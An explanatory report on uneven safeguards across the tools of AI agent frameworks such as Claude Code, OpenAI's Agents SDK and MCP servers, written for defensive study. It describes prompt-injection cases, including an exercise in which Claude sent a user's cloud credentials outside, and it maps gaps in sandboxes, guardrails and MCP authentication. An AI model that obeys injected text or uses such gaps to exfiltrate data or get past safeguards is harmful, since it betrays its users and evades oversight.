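# Uneven safeguards across the tools of an AI agent framework

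## Agents, their tools and the safeguards placed on them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools and reading their results. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as one that reads a file, fetches a web page or executes a command. The agent framework is the software that presents the tools to the model, receives its tool calls and runs them. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, contains such a framework. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework are kits that developers use to build their own agents.

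Agent frameworks often protect some of their tools more than others. In Claude Code, for example, the operating system can confine the shell commands that the model runs, but the tools that read and edit files work outside that confinement. Whether such a difference matters depends on what happens during a tool call and where software can stop the call.

### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a five-step sequence. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's name, a description of when to use it, and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool takes and their types. The model returns a tool call, here the name of a weather tool and the argument "Paris". The application runs the tool's code and sends the output back to the model, which then either writes its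 answer or calls another tool. An agent repeats this loop for as long as the task requires.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a request, which other software carries out. This separation makes safeguards possible, because code outside the model can still refuse a request even when hostile text has misled the model. The model receives only a tool's schema, never the code behind it, so it has no information about whether the tool checks its arguments.

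### Where the tools come from

Built-in tools, such as Claude Code's shell and file tools, ship with the framework and usually run on the user's own machine. Developers also add their own tools, often called "function tools", for tasks such as looking up an order or querying a company database. Hosted tools run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic, for instance, runs web search and code execution itself, and a call has usually finished before the application receives any record of it.

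The remaining tools sit on MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The framework asks the server for its list of tools, adds them to what the model sees, and forwards any calls. In the Model Context Protocol's architecture, servers may be local programs or remote services, and the application that connects to them is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. Users often find MCP servers in a registry, a public list from which they can also install plugins and skills. (A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability.)

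Vendors do not use these labels consistently. Mistral, a French AI company, uses "built-in" for tools that run in its own cloud, which most other vendors would call "hosted". Anthropic publishes the schemas for a shell tool and a text editor but leaves customers to run the tools. The tool list for Microsoft's Agent Framework includes one shell that runs on OpenAI's infrastructure and another that is part of GitHub Copilot's command-line program, where a permission handler controls it. Two tools with the same name can therefore run on different machines under different controls.

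According to OpenAI's *Using tools*, developers can attach hosted tools, function tools and hosted MCP tools to the same agent, while the code that operates a shell or a computer screen runs in the developer's own environment. The model receives all these tools in one list, but different authors wrote the programs behind them, and a check in one program does not protect the others.

### Prompt injection and the well-formed call

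Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads that steers the agent into actions its user did not want. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. David C argues that this problem differs from older attacks in which data passes for instructions. A database can keep a query separate from the values inserted into it, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker can directly use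 every tool the agent has.

Current models resist most such attempts, but a substantial share still succeed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, tested attacks on undefended agents. A language model judged 19.6% of the attacks successful, while a rule-based check found 15.4%. Benchmark rates do not transfer directly to real deployments, where the attacks and the defenses both differ. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can plant text in many places, because only one attempt has to work.

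The schema does not catch a manipulated call, because it describes the form of an argument and almost nothing about its meaning. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) notes that two arguments may both have the type "string" although one holds a database query and the other a web address, and each needs its own check. In one example, the server for a web page screenshot tool checked that the argument was an address of some kind, but not that it led to a web page, so the tool would also return pictures of files on the machine where it ran. The server lacked a check that accepts only web addresses and refuses those that point back into the machine or its private network.

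Many other tools also have flaws. Ananto and colleagues tested 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools and verified bugs in 343 tools on 118 servers. Of the 253 distinct bugs, 64 were grave flaws that let a tool reach files outside its permitted folder, while 115 were milder ones in which a tool repeated dangerous input in its output without neutralizing it. Many of the 3,405 tools never ran successfully in the test, so the true share of tools with bugs may well be higher than the one in ten found.

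Frameworks do not necessarily supply the safeguards that their tools lack. Ananto and colleagues got six frameworks to execute a call whose tool name and arguments an outsider had written in full. In the case they document most closely, which used the LangGraph framework and harmless stand-in tools, there was no check between the model's output and the tool on whether the call should run. They reported the missing check to LangGraph's maintainers.

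Restricting which tools an agent may use gives only partial protection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested 90 cases in which the planted text tampers with the user's own task instead of replacing it. For example, an injected line might change the account number on an invoice that the user asked the agent to pay. A defense that restricted the agent's tools reduced the success rate of these attacks only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the attacks mostly used tools that the task required anyway.

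### The safeguards and who supplies them

A safeguard is any control on a tool. Seven are in common use, and they come from different hands.

Authentication, which establishes who is making a request, is mainly the job of the tool's author. It matters most for remote MCP servers. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that these are ordinary web interfaces that accept requests from any program able to send them. Leaving a tool off the list that some users see does not stop them from calling it. Authentication blocks unknown callers but does not protect against prompt injection, because a misled agent makes its requests with its user's valid credentials.

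The tool's author is also responsible for input checks. The protocol's current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all tool inputs and to control access. Microsoft similarly advises developers of function tools to treat the model's arguments like input from an unknown web user, and to resolve any file path in full before testing whether it lies in an allowed folder. A good input check stops values that no legitimate call would contain, but it would accept the altered account number because that number is valid.

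The framework applies permission rules before a tool runs to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. The user or an administrator writes these rules. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, Claude Code evaluates its rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies them to every tool, including the shell and MCP tools. The framework checks each call only as written, so the rules don't control what a script does once it has been allowed to start. Under the MCP specification, applications must distrust a server's own description of how its tools behave unless they trust the server, so a framework cannot safely base its rules on an untrusted server's description.

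A sandbox can control what a process does after it starts. The operating system limits which files and network addresses the process can reach, whatever the process tries to do. A sandbox needs both the file limits and the network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out secret files, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and regain the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, covers only shell commands and the processes they start, and does not work on native Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. A sandbox also allows any action within its limits. Anthropic warns that a file's contents can still leak if the agent is allowed to read the file and reach the network.

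Guardrails are checks that a framework runs on a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The framework provides the place for the check, and the developer usually writes it, sometimes using a second model to judge the content. Guardrails can catch problems that file and network limits would miss, such as a password in an outgoing message, but they may not cover every tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails in the Agents SDK apply to function tools but not to hosted tools or the built-in shell, file-patching and computer-control tools. Guardrails on the user's input run alongside the model by default, so a tool may already have acted by the time one detects a problem. Detection also varies by type of attack. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a defense that finds and removes injected text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but attacks that tampered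 with the state of the task still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

Human approval requires the framework to pause the run so that the user can judge the request. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the run stops before the tool executes, and the same run resumes after the application records the user's decision. Developers can also save a paused run and return to it later. Approval can stop a call that every automatic check would pass, but only if the user reads and understands the request, which becomes less likely with every prompt. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents the sandbox partly as a way to reduce "the need for constant permission prompts". Microsoft's framework runs every tool without approval unless the developer asks for it, though Microsoft recommends turning approval on for tools that change data, send messages or expose sensitive information.

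Logging doesn't stop a harmful action as it happens, but it may be the only way to learn that something went wrong. Both frameworks and tool authors can provide it. David C suggests recording tool use and perhaps the model's full input and output, because attackers tend to need several tries and the failed calls can reveal them. Microsoft warns developers never to log full messages in production, since they may contain personal data. Both pieces of advice are sensible, so an agent's owner has to compromise between them.

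Registries act earlier than all seven. A registry can review a package before listing it and keep out plainly malicious code, but the review can't control what a tool does after it is installed.

### A coverage table

Gaps are easier to see in a table when there are several tools and seven safeguards. The example here is an invented office assistant with five tools. The shell and the file reader came with the framework, the model's provider hosts the web fetcher, the owner's developers wrote the email sender, and the calendar is on a remote MCP server. "Yes" means the tool needs the safeguard and has it, "missing" means the tool needs it but lacks it, and a dash means the owner has decided the tool does not need it.

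| Tool | Authentication | Permission rule | Input check | Sandbox | Guardrail | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| File reader | – | missing | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Web fetcher | – | yes | yes | – | missing | – | yes |
| Email sender | yes | yes | missing | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Calendar | missing | yes | yes | – | missing | missing | yes |

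No rule limits the file reader, so it can open the password files that the sandbox hides from the shell. Nothing screens the web fetcher's pages for injected text, and the email sender accepts any recipient. The calendar is the least protected tool. Its server accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, and its invitations carry text to outsiders, as emails do, but skip the scan for secrets and the approval prompt that emails must pass. Coverage is the share of required tool-safeguard pairs in which the safeguard actually operates. Here it is 16 of 22, or 73%.

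Some differences in safeguards exist because the tools carry different risks. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's file and web tools outside the sandbox because, it says, they "do not spawn arbitrary code", and controls them with permission rules instead. Similarly, if a tool's documented purpose is to run code, Ananto and colleagues do not count it as a flaw that the tool runs the code it receives.

A safeguard left out by oversight can look the same from outside as one left out deliberately. For example, an owner may protect emails but not calendar invitations because they never thought of the calendar as a way to send messages. Others can tell the difference only if the reason was recorded. Users can also overlook a gap that the vendor left deliberately. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that the most common mistake with Claude Code is to assume that the sandbox restricts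 everything the program reads.

This report covers gaps in safeguards between tools that the same agent can call during the same task. Differences between unrelated products are a separate matter. If one company's shell has a sandbox and a rival's has none, a buyer may have reason to prefer the first, but the missing sandbox does not weaken an agent built on the first product.

People who build and secure agents hold four views on how to protect an agent's tools. Some would match each tool's safeguards to its risks, and others would leave protection to each tool's author. A third group would put a shared boundary (a single enforcement point that every call must pass) around all the tools, and a fourth would admit only vetted tools. They disagree about why gaps in protection arise, whether one unprotected tool undoes the protection of the rest, and whether audits can find the gaps.

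## The case for giving different tools different safeguards

Supporters of unequal protection argue that each tool's safeguards should match the harm the tool could do. A shell can run any program, and nobody can list in advance everything a program might do, so the shell needs a sandbox. Permission rules may be enough for a tool that only opens files or fetches web pages, because it is easier to control. If so, putting the heaviest safeguard on every tool would slow the agent and tire its users without making it much safer.

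### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into two parts: how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage, or "blast radius", keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. Giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine at Anthropic, though the company's engineers would have refused to do so a year earlier.

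Anthropic's engineers do not expect the likelihood of a successful prompt injection to reach zero. On a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt the attack over 100 attempts. Anthropic therefore limits what an agent can reach first, and only then tries to influence what the model tends to do.

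An invented example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose attackers misdirect one call in 100,000, regardless of the tool. A tool that looks up train times could waste at most $10 of someone's time, so its expected loss is a hundredth of a cent per call. A shell that could destroy data worth $1 million has an expected loss of $10 per call. If a safeguard works and costs five cents of delay and attention per call, it is worth having on the shell but not on the train lookup. This reasoning depends on estimating the worst case correctly, and an owner can easily underestimate the harm that a seemingly harmless tool could do.

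The engineers mostly compare whole products, so applying their reasoning to single tools goes further than they do. But they make a similar point about permissions when they say that an organization can deploy an agent far more widely if it only reads a database than if it can write to a live system.

### Why rules can control a file reader but not a shell

Permission rules work well when the framework can determine from a call what the tool will do. For example, Claude Code's Read tool takes a file path, and Claude Code can identify the file it leads to, even if the path is a symbolic link (a pointer to a file elsewhere). According to Anthropic, a rule that denies reading applies if either the link or the file behind it matches, while a rule that allows reading applies only if both match. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

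A shell command is much harder to judge because it is a small program that may start others. Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and recognizes common file-reading commands such as `cat`, so a ban on reading a file covers them too. But a rule against a program can miss commands that invoke it in a different form, and a ban on reading a file does not stop a Python script from opening it. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold whatever a command does.

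Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the file and web tools run outside the sandbox because they do not start arbitrary code. This reason is also about how predictable the tools are, and does not imply that the files they open are less sensitive. Reading a private key could do more damage than most shell commands, but Claude Code can at least identify the file before the tool opens it.

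### What heavier safeguards cost

Human approval is probably the most burdensome safeguard, because it uses up attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people examine each prompt less carefully as the number of prompts grows. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

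Sandboxing the shell can reduce the attention users spend on approvals. Anthropic reports that it cut permission prompts by 84%. This reduction depends on a setting that lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, that setting is now off by default, although it was on in versions before 2.1.324. So although the attention that prompts take is a good argument against requiring approval for every tool, it is a poor argument against sandboxing more tools.

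Compatibility is a more serious problem for sandboxes. Anthropic lists Docker, which runs software in containers, and the file-watching program watchman as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers cannot connect from inside it, even to a host the user has allowed, because they do not use the proxy the sandbox routes traffic through. Users can exempt such programs, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that a broad exemption for Docker covers everything Docker can do. A sandbox too strict for everyday work can thus lead users to run some of their most powerful programs outside it.

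The cost in speed seems small. In May 2026, Anthropic described the sandbox's overhead as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower.

Virtual machines, which run a complete second operating system, have bigger drawbacks. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, originally ran entirely inside one. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working and Claude could not help the user fix it. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Its engineers say this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach.

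Cowork's designers also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. The servers were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the machine tended to break the software they depended on. Some servers had to run outside it anyway, because they worked with other programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Cowork is useful evidence for unequal protection because its designers started with one boundary around everything and gave it up after using it. However, none of their reasons for moving the servers was that they are less dangerous than the code that stayed inside.

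### Which parts of Claude Code each safeguard covers

Claude Code's two main layers of control, permission rules and the sandbox, overlap only for shell commands. The table shows what each layer covers as of late 2026.

| Part of Claude Code | Check before it acts | Sandbox, when turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the processes they start | Permission rules, based on the text of the command | Yes |
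| File tools | Permission rules, based on the path | No |
| Web fetcher | Permission rules, based on the domain | No |
| Local MCP servers | Permission rules, based on the name of the tool | No |
| Hooks | A trust prompt, if they come with a project | No |
| Control of the screen | A prompt for each application | No |

Hooks are commands that Claude Code, rather than the model, runs at set moments, such as before each tool call. Both hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access to the machine.

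The sandbox's default limits are uneven too. Once a user turns the sandbox on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files as blocked. By default, no domains are approved, so a connection to a new domain needs approval.

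The sandbox also blocks commands from changing the files from which Claude Code loads its settings, even in folders where commands may otherwise write. A command that could edit those files could add a hook or an MCP server, which would then run outside the sandbox.

#### One policy in two places

Suppose a user adds a folder called "secrets" to the sandbox's list of forbidden reads. The operating system then blocks shell commands, and any scripts they start, from reading files in that folder. But if the model calls the Read tool on one of those files, the sandbox's list has no effect. Only the permission rules apply, and in Manual mode they let the tool read files inside the project folder without asking the user.

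A user can block both the Read tool and the shell from reading a path with one permission rule, as long as the sandbox is running. Anthropic explains that Claude Code copies its permission rules against reading a path into the sandbox's own list. Rules in the sandbox's list are not copied back. The University of Vermont tells its users to write a permission rule for any path that Claude should never touch. Neither list restricts local MCP servers or hooks, so they can still open files at that path.

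A list of allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox settings limits shell commands but not the web fetcher. But if the user writes a permission rule that allows the web fetcher to visit a domain, Claude Code also adds that domain to the sandbox's list. Permission rules that block a domain apply to the sandbox too.

Restricting Claude Code to a fixed list of domains is harder. One setting makes the sandbox refuse every domain outside its list, but it applies only to shell commands. For the web fetcher, an allow rule only removes the prompt for the domains it names. The user cannot block all domains and then make exceptions, because deny rules override allow rules. The permission mode determines how Claude Code handles requests for other domains. In Manual mode it prompts the user, while in `dontAsk` mode it refuses every call that would otherwise need a prompt.

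Some users want different limits on web fetching and shell commands. Anthropic describes a configuration that lets the agent fetch any web page freely but still requires approval for shell commands to reach new domains. Someone using the agent for research could reasonably prefer this, because a downloaded page does nothing by itself, while a shell command can download a program and run it.

#### When the sandbox does not start

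When the sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs shell commands without it by default. These commands still go through the usual permission checks, so a user who is watching still sees the prompts, but the operating system does not enforce the sandbox's limits. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. According to Anthropic, if that setting is on and the sandbox fails later, while it is initializing, the session continues but Claude Code refuses every command that should run in the sandbox.

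A single command can also run outside a working sandbox. By default, when the sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But Anthropic notes that an existing rule allowing the command also approves the second attempt, without a prompt. A user who wrote the rule only to avoid repeated prompts may not know that it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. Another setting turns these second attempts off.

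### OpenAI's Agents SDK

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer attaches each tool guardrail to a particular function tool. Before the tool runs, the guardrail can let the call continue, reject it with a message to the model, or stop the whole run with an error. A second guardrail can check the result in the same way and replace it. In a code sample from OpenAI, one guardrail rejects any call whose text contains the characters that mark a secret key, and another removes results that contain those characters.

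In March 2026, OpenAI's online documentation listed hosted tools and the built-in shell, patch and computer-control tools as excluded from tool guardrails. By November, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* stated the rule more briefly, saying that tool guardrails run on the function tools to which developers attach them. Even a function tool is therefore covered only if the developer remembers to attach a guardrail to it.

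It is unclear whether guardrails run on tools from local MCP servers. The March documentation lists these tools as neither covered nor excluded. The November guide recommends human approval for sensitive MCP actions but does not state that guardrails run on them. A developer who wants a guardrail on such a tool needs to test whether it runs in their installed version.

Guardrails on the agent as a whole do not fill these gaps. When several agents work in a chain, a guardrail on the user's input runs only for the first agent, and a guardrail on the output runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. Supporters of uneven safeguards recommend something similar.

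OpenAI's documents give no reason for excluding some tools from guardrails. Hosted tools are probably excluded because they run on OpenAI's servers, where the developer's code can't run before each call. That doesn't explain the exclusion of the shell and patch tools, which run in the developer's own environment. The exclusions also don't seem to be based on risk, since a function that looks up a customer's order can have a guardrail but a shell can't.

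The shell's lack of a guardrail may matter less than it seems. A guardrail that inspects the text of shell commands would have the same trouble as Claude Code's permission rules, because the text doesn't reveal everything a command will do. A sandbox suits a shell better, and OpenAI added sandbox support to the kit in April 2026. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* calls this "sandbox-aware orchestration", and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK with new sandbox support for safer AI agents* reports that agents can run commands and edit code in protected environments. But a shell with only a sandbox still lacks the check for secrets in outgoing data that a guardrail could provide.

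### Powerful tools with weak safeguards

Critics object that the tools left out of the sandbox include some of the most powerful ones. If safeguards were assigned by risk, local MCP servers would be among the first candidates to be sandboxed. They are separate programs that can run whatever code their developers wrote, so Anthropic's reason for leaving out the file and web tools does not apply to them. A permission rule can stop the model from calling an MCP tool, but it cannot control what the server does once a call is allowed.

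Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hook in a malicious project would run as soon as a developer opened it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

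Anthropic's argument for treating local MCP servers differently is about responsibility, not risk. It regards them as software that a user has chosen to install, and in Cowork it lets administrators decide which ones to enable. A careful user can read a local server's code and keep it at one version, whereas a remote server can change after the user has approved it. How much this protects users depends on whether anyone reads the code.

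#### Human approval

One reply to the critics is that a person can approve powerful actions. OpenAI recommends a pause for approval before the agent edits files, runs shell commands or takes sensitive actions through MCP. Unlike a tool guardrail, an approval can cover the shell. For authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI also says that a separate reviewer or policy program should compare each sensitive call with the written scope of the job, and that the system should refuse the call if the review times out. Even with this review, OpenAI tells developers to enforce independent limits on file and network access.

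How well approval works also depends on who gives it. Anthropic considers approval workable for Claude Code because most of its users are developers, who can read shell commands. Cowork's users often can't, so Cowork runs the agent's commands in a virtual machine, which doesn't rely on the user to judge them. The same kind of tool can need different safeguards depending on who supervises it.

Approval fails when the attacker has deceived the person who gives it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defenses had little to detect, since the instruction came from the user. The engineers conclude that only limits on file and network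 access would have stopped the attack.

#### A boundary around the whole process

The other reply is to leave Claude Code's internal safeguards unequal and run the entire program inside an outer boundary, so that the file tools, MCP servers and hooks are subject to the same limits as the shell. Anthropic offers several ways to do this, which differ mainly in how much setup they take. Its sandbox runtime wraps the whole process without containers and takes little work, but it is still a beta research preview. A container takes more work. A virtual machine on the user's own equipment takes the most and separates the agent most strongly from the rest of the computer. Anthropic also runs sessions in virtual machines on its own servers, and these sessions need almost no setup.

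An outer boundary reduces the need to protect each tool separately, which some people see as a reason to enclose every tool from the start, but specific checks are still needed. Cowork's virtual machine had to allow connections to Anthropic's service because the product cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to that service under an attacker's account. The network filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's session token.

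Anthropic says that the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient when Claude Code works fully unattended. It tells users who turn off permission prompts always to run the whole process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. Without the prompts, the file tools lose much of the control that justified leaving them outside the sandbox. Even with the prompts on, nothing limits what the MCP servers' own code can do.

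## The case for leaving protection to each tool's author

Limits on files and network addresses can stop a tool from reaching the wrong place, but they can't distinguish a proper request to a permitted service from an improper one. Some developers would therefore leave most of an agent's protection to the people who write its tools. They argue that only a tool's author knows what its arguments mean, and that an open protocol has to suit both a script on a laptop and a bank.

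### Why only the tool can check its arguments

A schema captures little of an argument's meaning, and the right check depends on what the tool does with the argument. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes three MCP servers that accepted strings without checking them properly. One searched a collection of documents and put the caller's text directly into a database query, so a caller could change the query. Its author released a patch. Another fetched web pages and accepted any address. Padilla inferred from response times that this included an internal address from which cloud machines obtain credentials, but retrieved no credentials. The server's author restricted the tool to approved domains. The third server pasted the caller's text into a template of instructions for a language model, which let the caller add new instructions. Its author changed it to neutralize the characters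 that separate the template's parts.

A framework could not have prevented all three flaws with one general check. A filter that strips apostrophes might protect some databases, but it would also break a search for "O'Brien". A list of approved domains would not protect a tool that searches documents.

Tool authors can now describe arguments more precisely. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the latest revision lets a schema include conditions and alternatives, so it could require one argument only when another has a certain value. But some checks depend on information that only the server has. The server may need to check symbolic links on its disk to determine whether a path leads out of the permitted folder, and it needs its database to determine whether a caller may see a customer's record.

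Repairs by the author also protect more agents, because a check added to a remote server covers every agent that uses the server, whichever framework the agent runs in, while a check added to one framework covers only that framework's users.

The tool's knowledge has limits too: a payment tool would still accept the altered account number from the invoice example.

### What Microsoft leaves to developers

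Microsoft's Agent Framework follows this division of labor. Microsoft calls security a shared responsibility in which the framework provides the components, and developers validate inputs and configure the tools. It advises developers to check arguments against known good values instead of searching for bad ones, and to limit the size of numbers and the length of text. For databases, it recommends parameterized queries, which keep the caller's text separate from the command.

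The framework also leaves authentication and encryption for the services behind the tools to the client software the developer chooses. It sets no limits on input length or request rate because, Microsoft explains, it "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario".

A thousand requests a minute may be normal for a tool that reads logs and alarming for one that sends emails, which is a good reason not to fix one limit for every tool. It is a weaker reason for having no limit at all, because a framework could start with a cautious limit and let developers raise it.

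The argument about meaning also does not apply to authentication, because software can establish who is calling a tool without interpreting what the caller wants. The case for leaving authentication to each tool's author depends instead on how much tools differ.

### One protocol for a script and a bank

A local MCP server usually runs as a child process of the agent framework and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). The server runs under the user's account, and other computers cannot reach it, so a login would add little. A bank's server is open to the internet and acts on customers' accounts, so it has to check who each caller is.

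The Model Context Protocol (MCP) therefore has separate rules for the two kinds of connection. Under its March 2025 rules, stdio servers should take any credentials they need from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The login rules apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

This difference explains why local servers need no login, but not why a login is optional for remote ones. The better argument for making it optional is that some remote servers have nothing to protect. A server that publishes train timetables, for example, could reasonably answer requests from anyone, and a compulsory login would burden its author and users for no benefit.

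### How MCP's authentication rules developed

The MCP specification calls its login rules "authorization", which strictly means deciding what a caller may do. Since March 2025 it has used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues the program an access token. The program attaches the token to each request, and the MCP server checks it.

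| Revision | Status of authorization | Main rules or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Outside the core specification | Clients and servers may agree on their own methods |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional | Implementations that support it must use OAuth 2.1; automatic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Optional | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | No change to its status listed | Clients can request permissions gradually; published client descriptions recommended |
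| 28 July 2026 | Optional | Clients must check the issuer's identity if the response includes it; automatic registration deprecated |

Anthropic left authentication out of the first revision of the Model Context Protocol but said it was considering ways to add it. The protocol's March 2025 changelog describes replacing an earlier HTTP connection, so servers could already communicate over HTTP before then. Authors could therefore put a server on the internet before the specification had any rules for logging in.

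The March 2025 revision added what the changelog calls a "comprehensive authorization framework". Supporting it was optional, but an author who did so had to meet many requirements. For example, every client had to use PKCE, which ties a login to the program that began it, so someone who intercepts the login code can't exchange it for a token.

When one agent uses several servers, a malicious server could obtain tokens. To prevent this, the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol required clients to specify the server for which they wanted a token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revision's authorization page still marked the whole authorization system as optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

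Clients also need a way to identify themselves to an authorization server they have never used. The March rules recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client registers itself automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the November changelog, instead recommends that the client publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its identity. None of the listed changes makes authorization compulsory.

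The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecates dynamic registration. Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires clients to keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and never reuse them with another. When a login response names the authorization server that issued it, the client must compare that name with the one it expected. Authorization servers only "should" include the name, though a later version is expected to require it.

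Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still states at the outset that authorization is optional. An MCP server that supports it must reject tokens issued for any other server, but a server without it can answer everyone and still comply with the authorization rules. The specification's page on tools requires access controls but leaves their form to the tool's author. The working draft of the specification's next revision keeps authorization optional.

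Over these revisions, then, the rules became much stricter for authors who chose to support authorization, but the choice remained theirs.

### What authors did with the choice

#### Remote servers in May 2026

The largest measurement of live servers comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidates and sent each an MCP greeting. They identified 7,973 as live MCP servers. When they checked 100 of these at random, only one was not an MCP server.

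Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the servers offered their tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or API key (a string that works like a password for programs).

Many of the open servers may have had little to protect. Most of those the researchers examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a customer management system that its owner had meant to keep internal. It had no authentication, so anyone who could connect could search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

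Authors who chose OAuth often implemented it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. They found flaws in dynamic client registration on 96.6% of the servers. Some registration services, for instance, let anonymous clients choose any return address, so a user who approved a deceptive request could send the login code to an outsider. The researchers reported the confirmed flaws to the vendors and obtained nine public vulnerability numbers.

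The 119 servers are not typical of all servers with OAuth. The researchers started with 2,428 and kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because they could not automate tests of the others. They then had to drop 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, and those servers may well be better protected than the ones that remained.

The MCP specification may also be partly responsible for the registration flaws. In March 2025 it recommended dynamic registration and called it crucial, because clients cannot know every server in advance. Authors still had to implement it safely, but those who followed the recommendation added a component that is hard to secure and that the specification now deprecates.

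#### Internet-facing servers in July 2026

Padilla's study, published in August 2026, examined fewer servers but tested their tools as well as their logins. In four scans between 15 and 24 July, Padilla collected candidates from eleven sources, including registries and code repositories. The scans confirmed 640 servers, and 414 of them went through the full set of tests. Padilla registered 68 vulnerabilities after checking them by hand. By publication, 19 were public and the other 49 remained confidential to give authors time to respond.

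Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of those restricted access with fixed tokens or API keys. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, offered tools without requiring any credential.

Neither percentage applies to all remote servers. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the MCP greeting, and did not test those that answered with an authentication error. This left out many of the servers most likely to have good authentication.

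Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication. This count is less certain than the count of 68 vulnerabilities because it relies largely on the tools' names and descriptions. If the descriptions are accurate, these are among the tools for which missing authentication matters most.

#### Open-source servers in October 2025

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, examined the credentials that MCP servers use to reach other services, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. The study came from Astrix, a company that sells products for managing software credentials. It used a language model to classify servers based on the README files of 5,205 open-source repositories. The model classified 88% of the servers as needing credentials. About 53% relied on API keys or access tokens that stay valid for a long time, and 8.5% used OAuth.

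These figures are rough. Skverer acknowledges that the model was probably wrong about whether some servers needed credentials, and it labeled the type "unknown" for 26.4% of servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages probably describe about 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the headline. The sample also favors popular projects.

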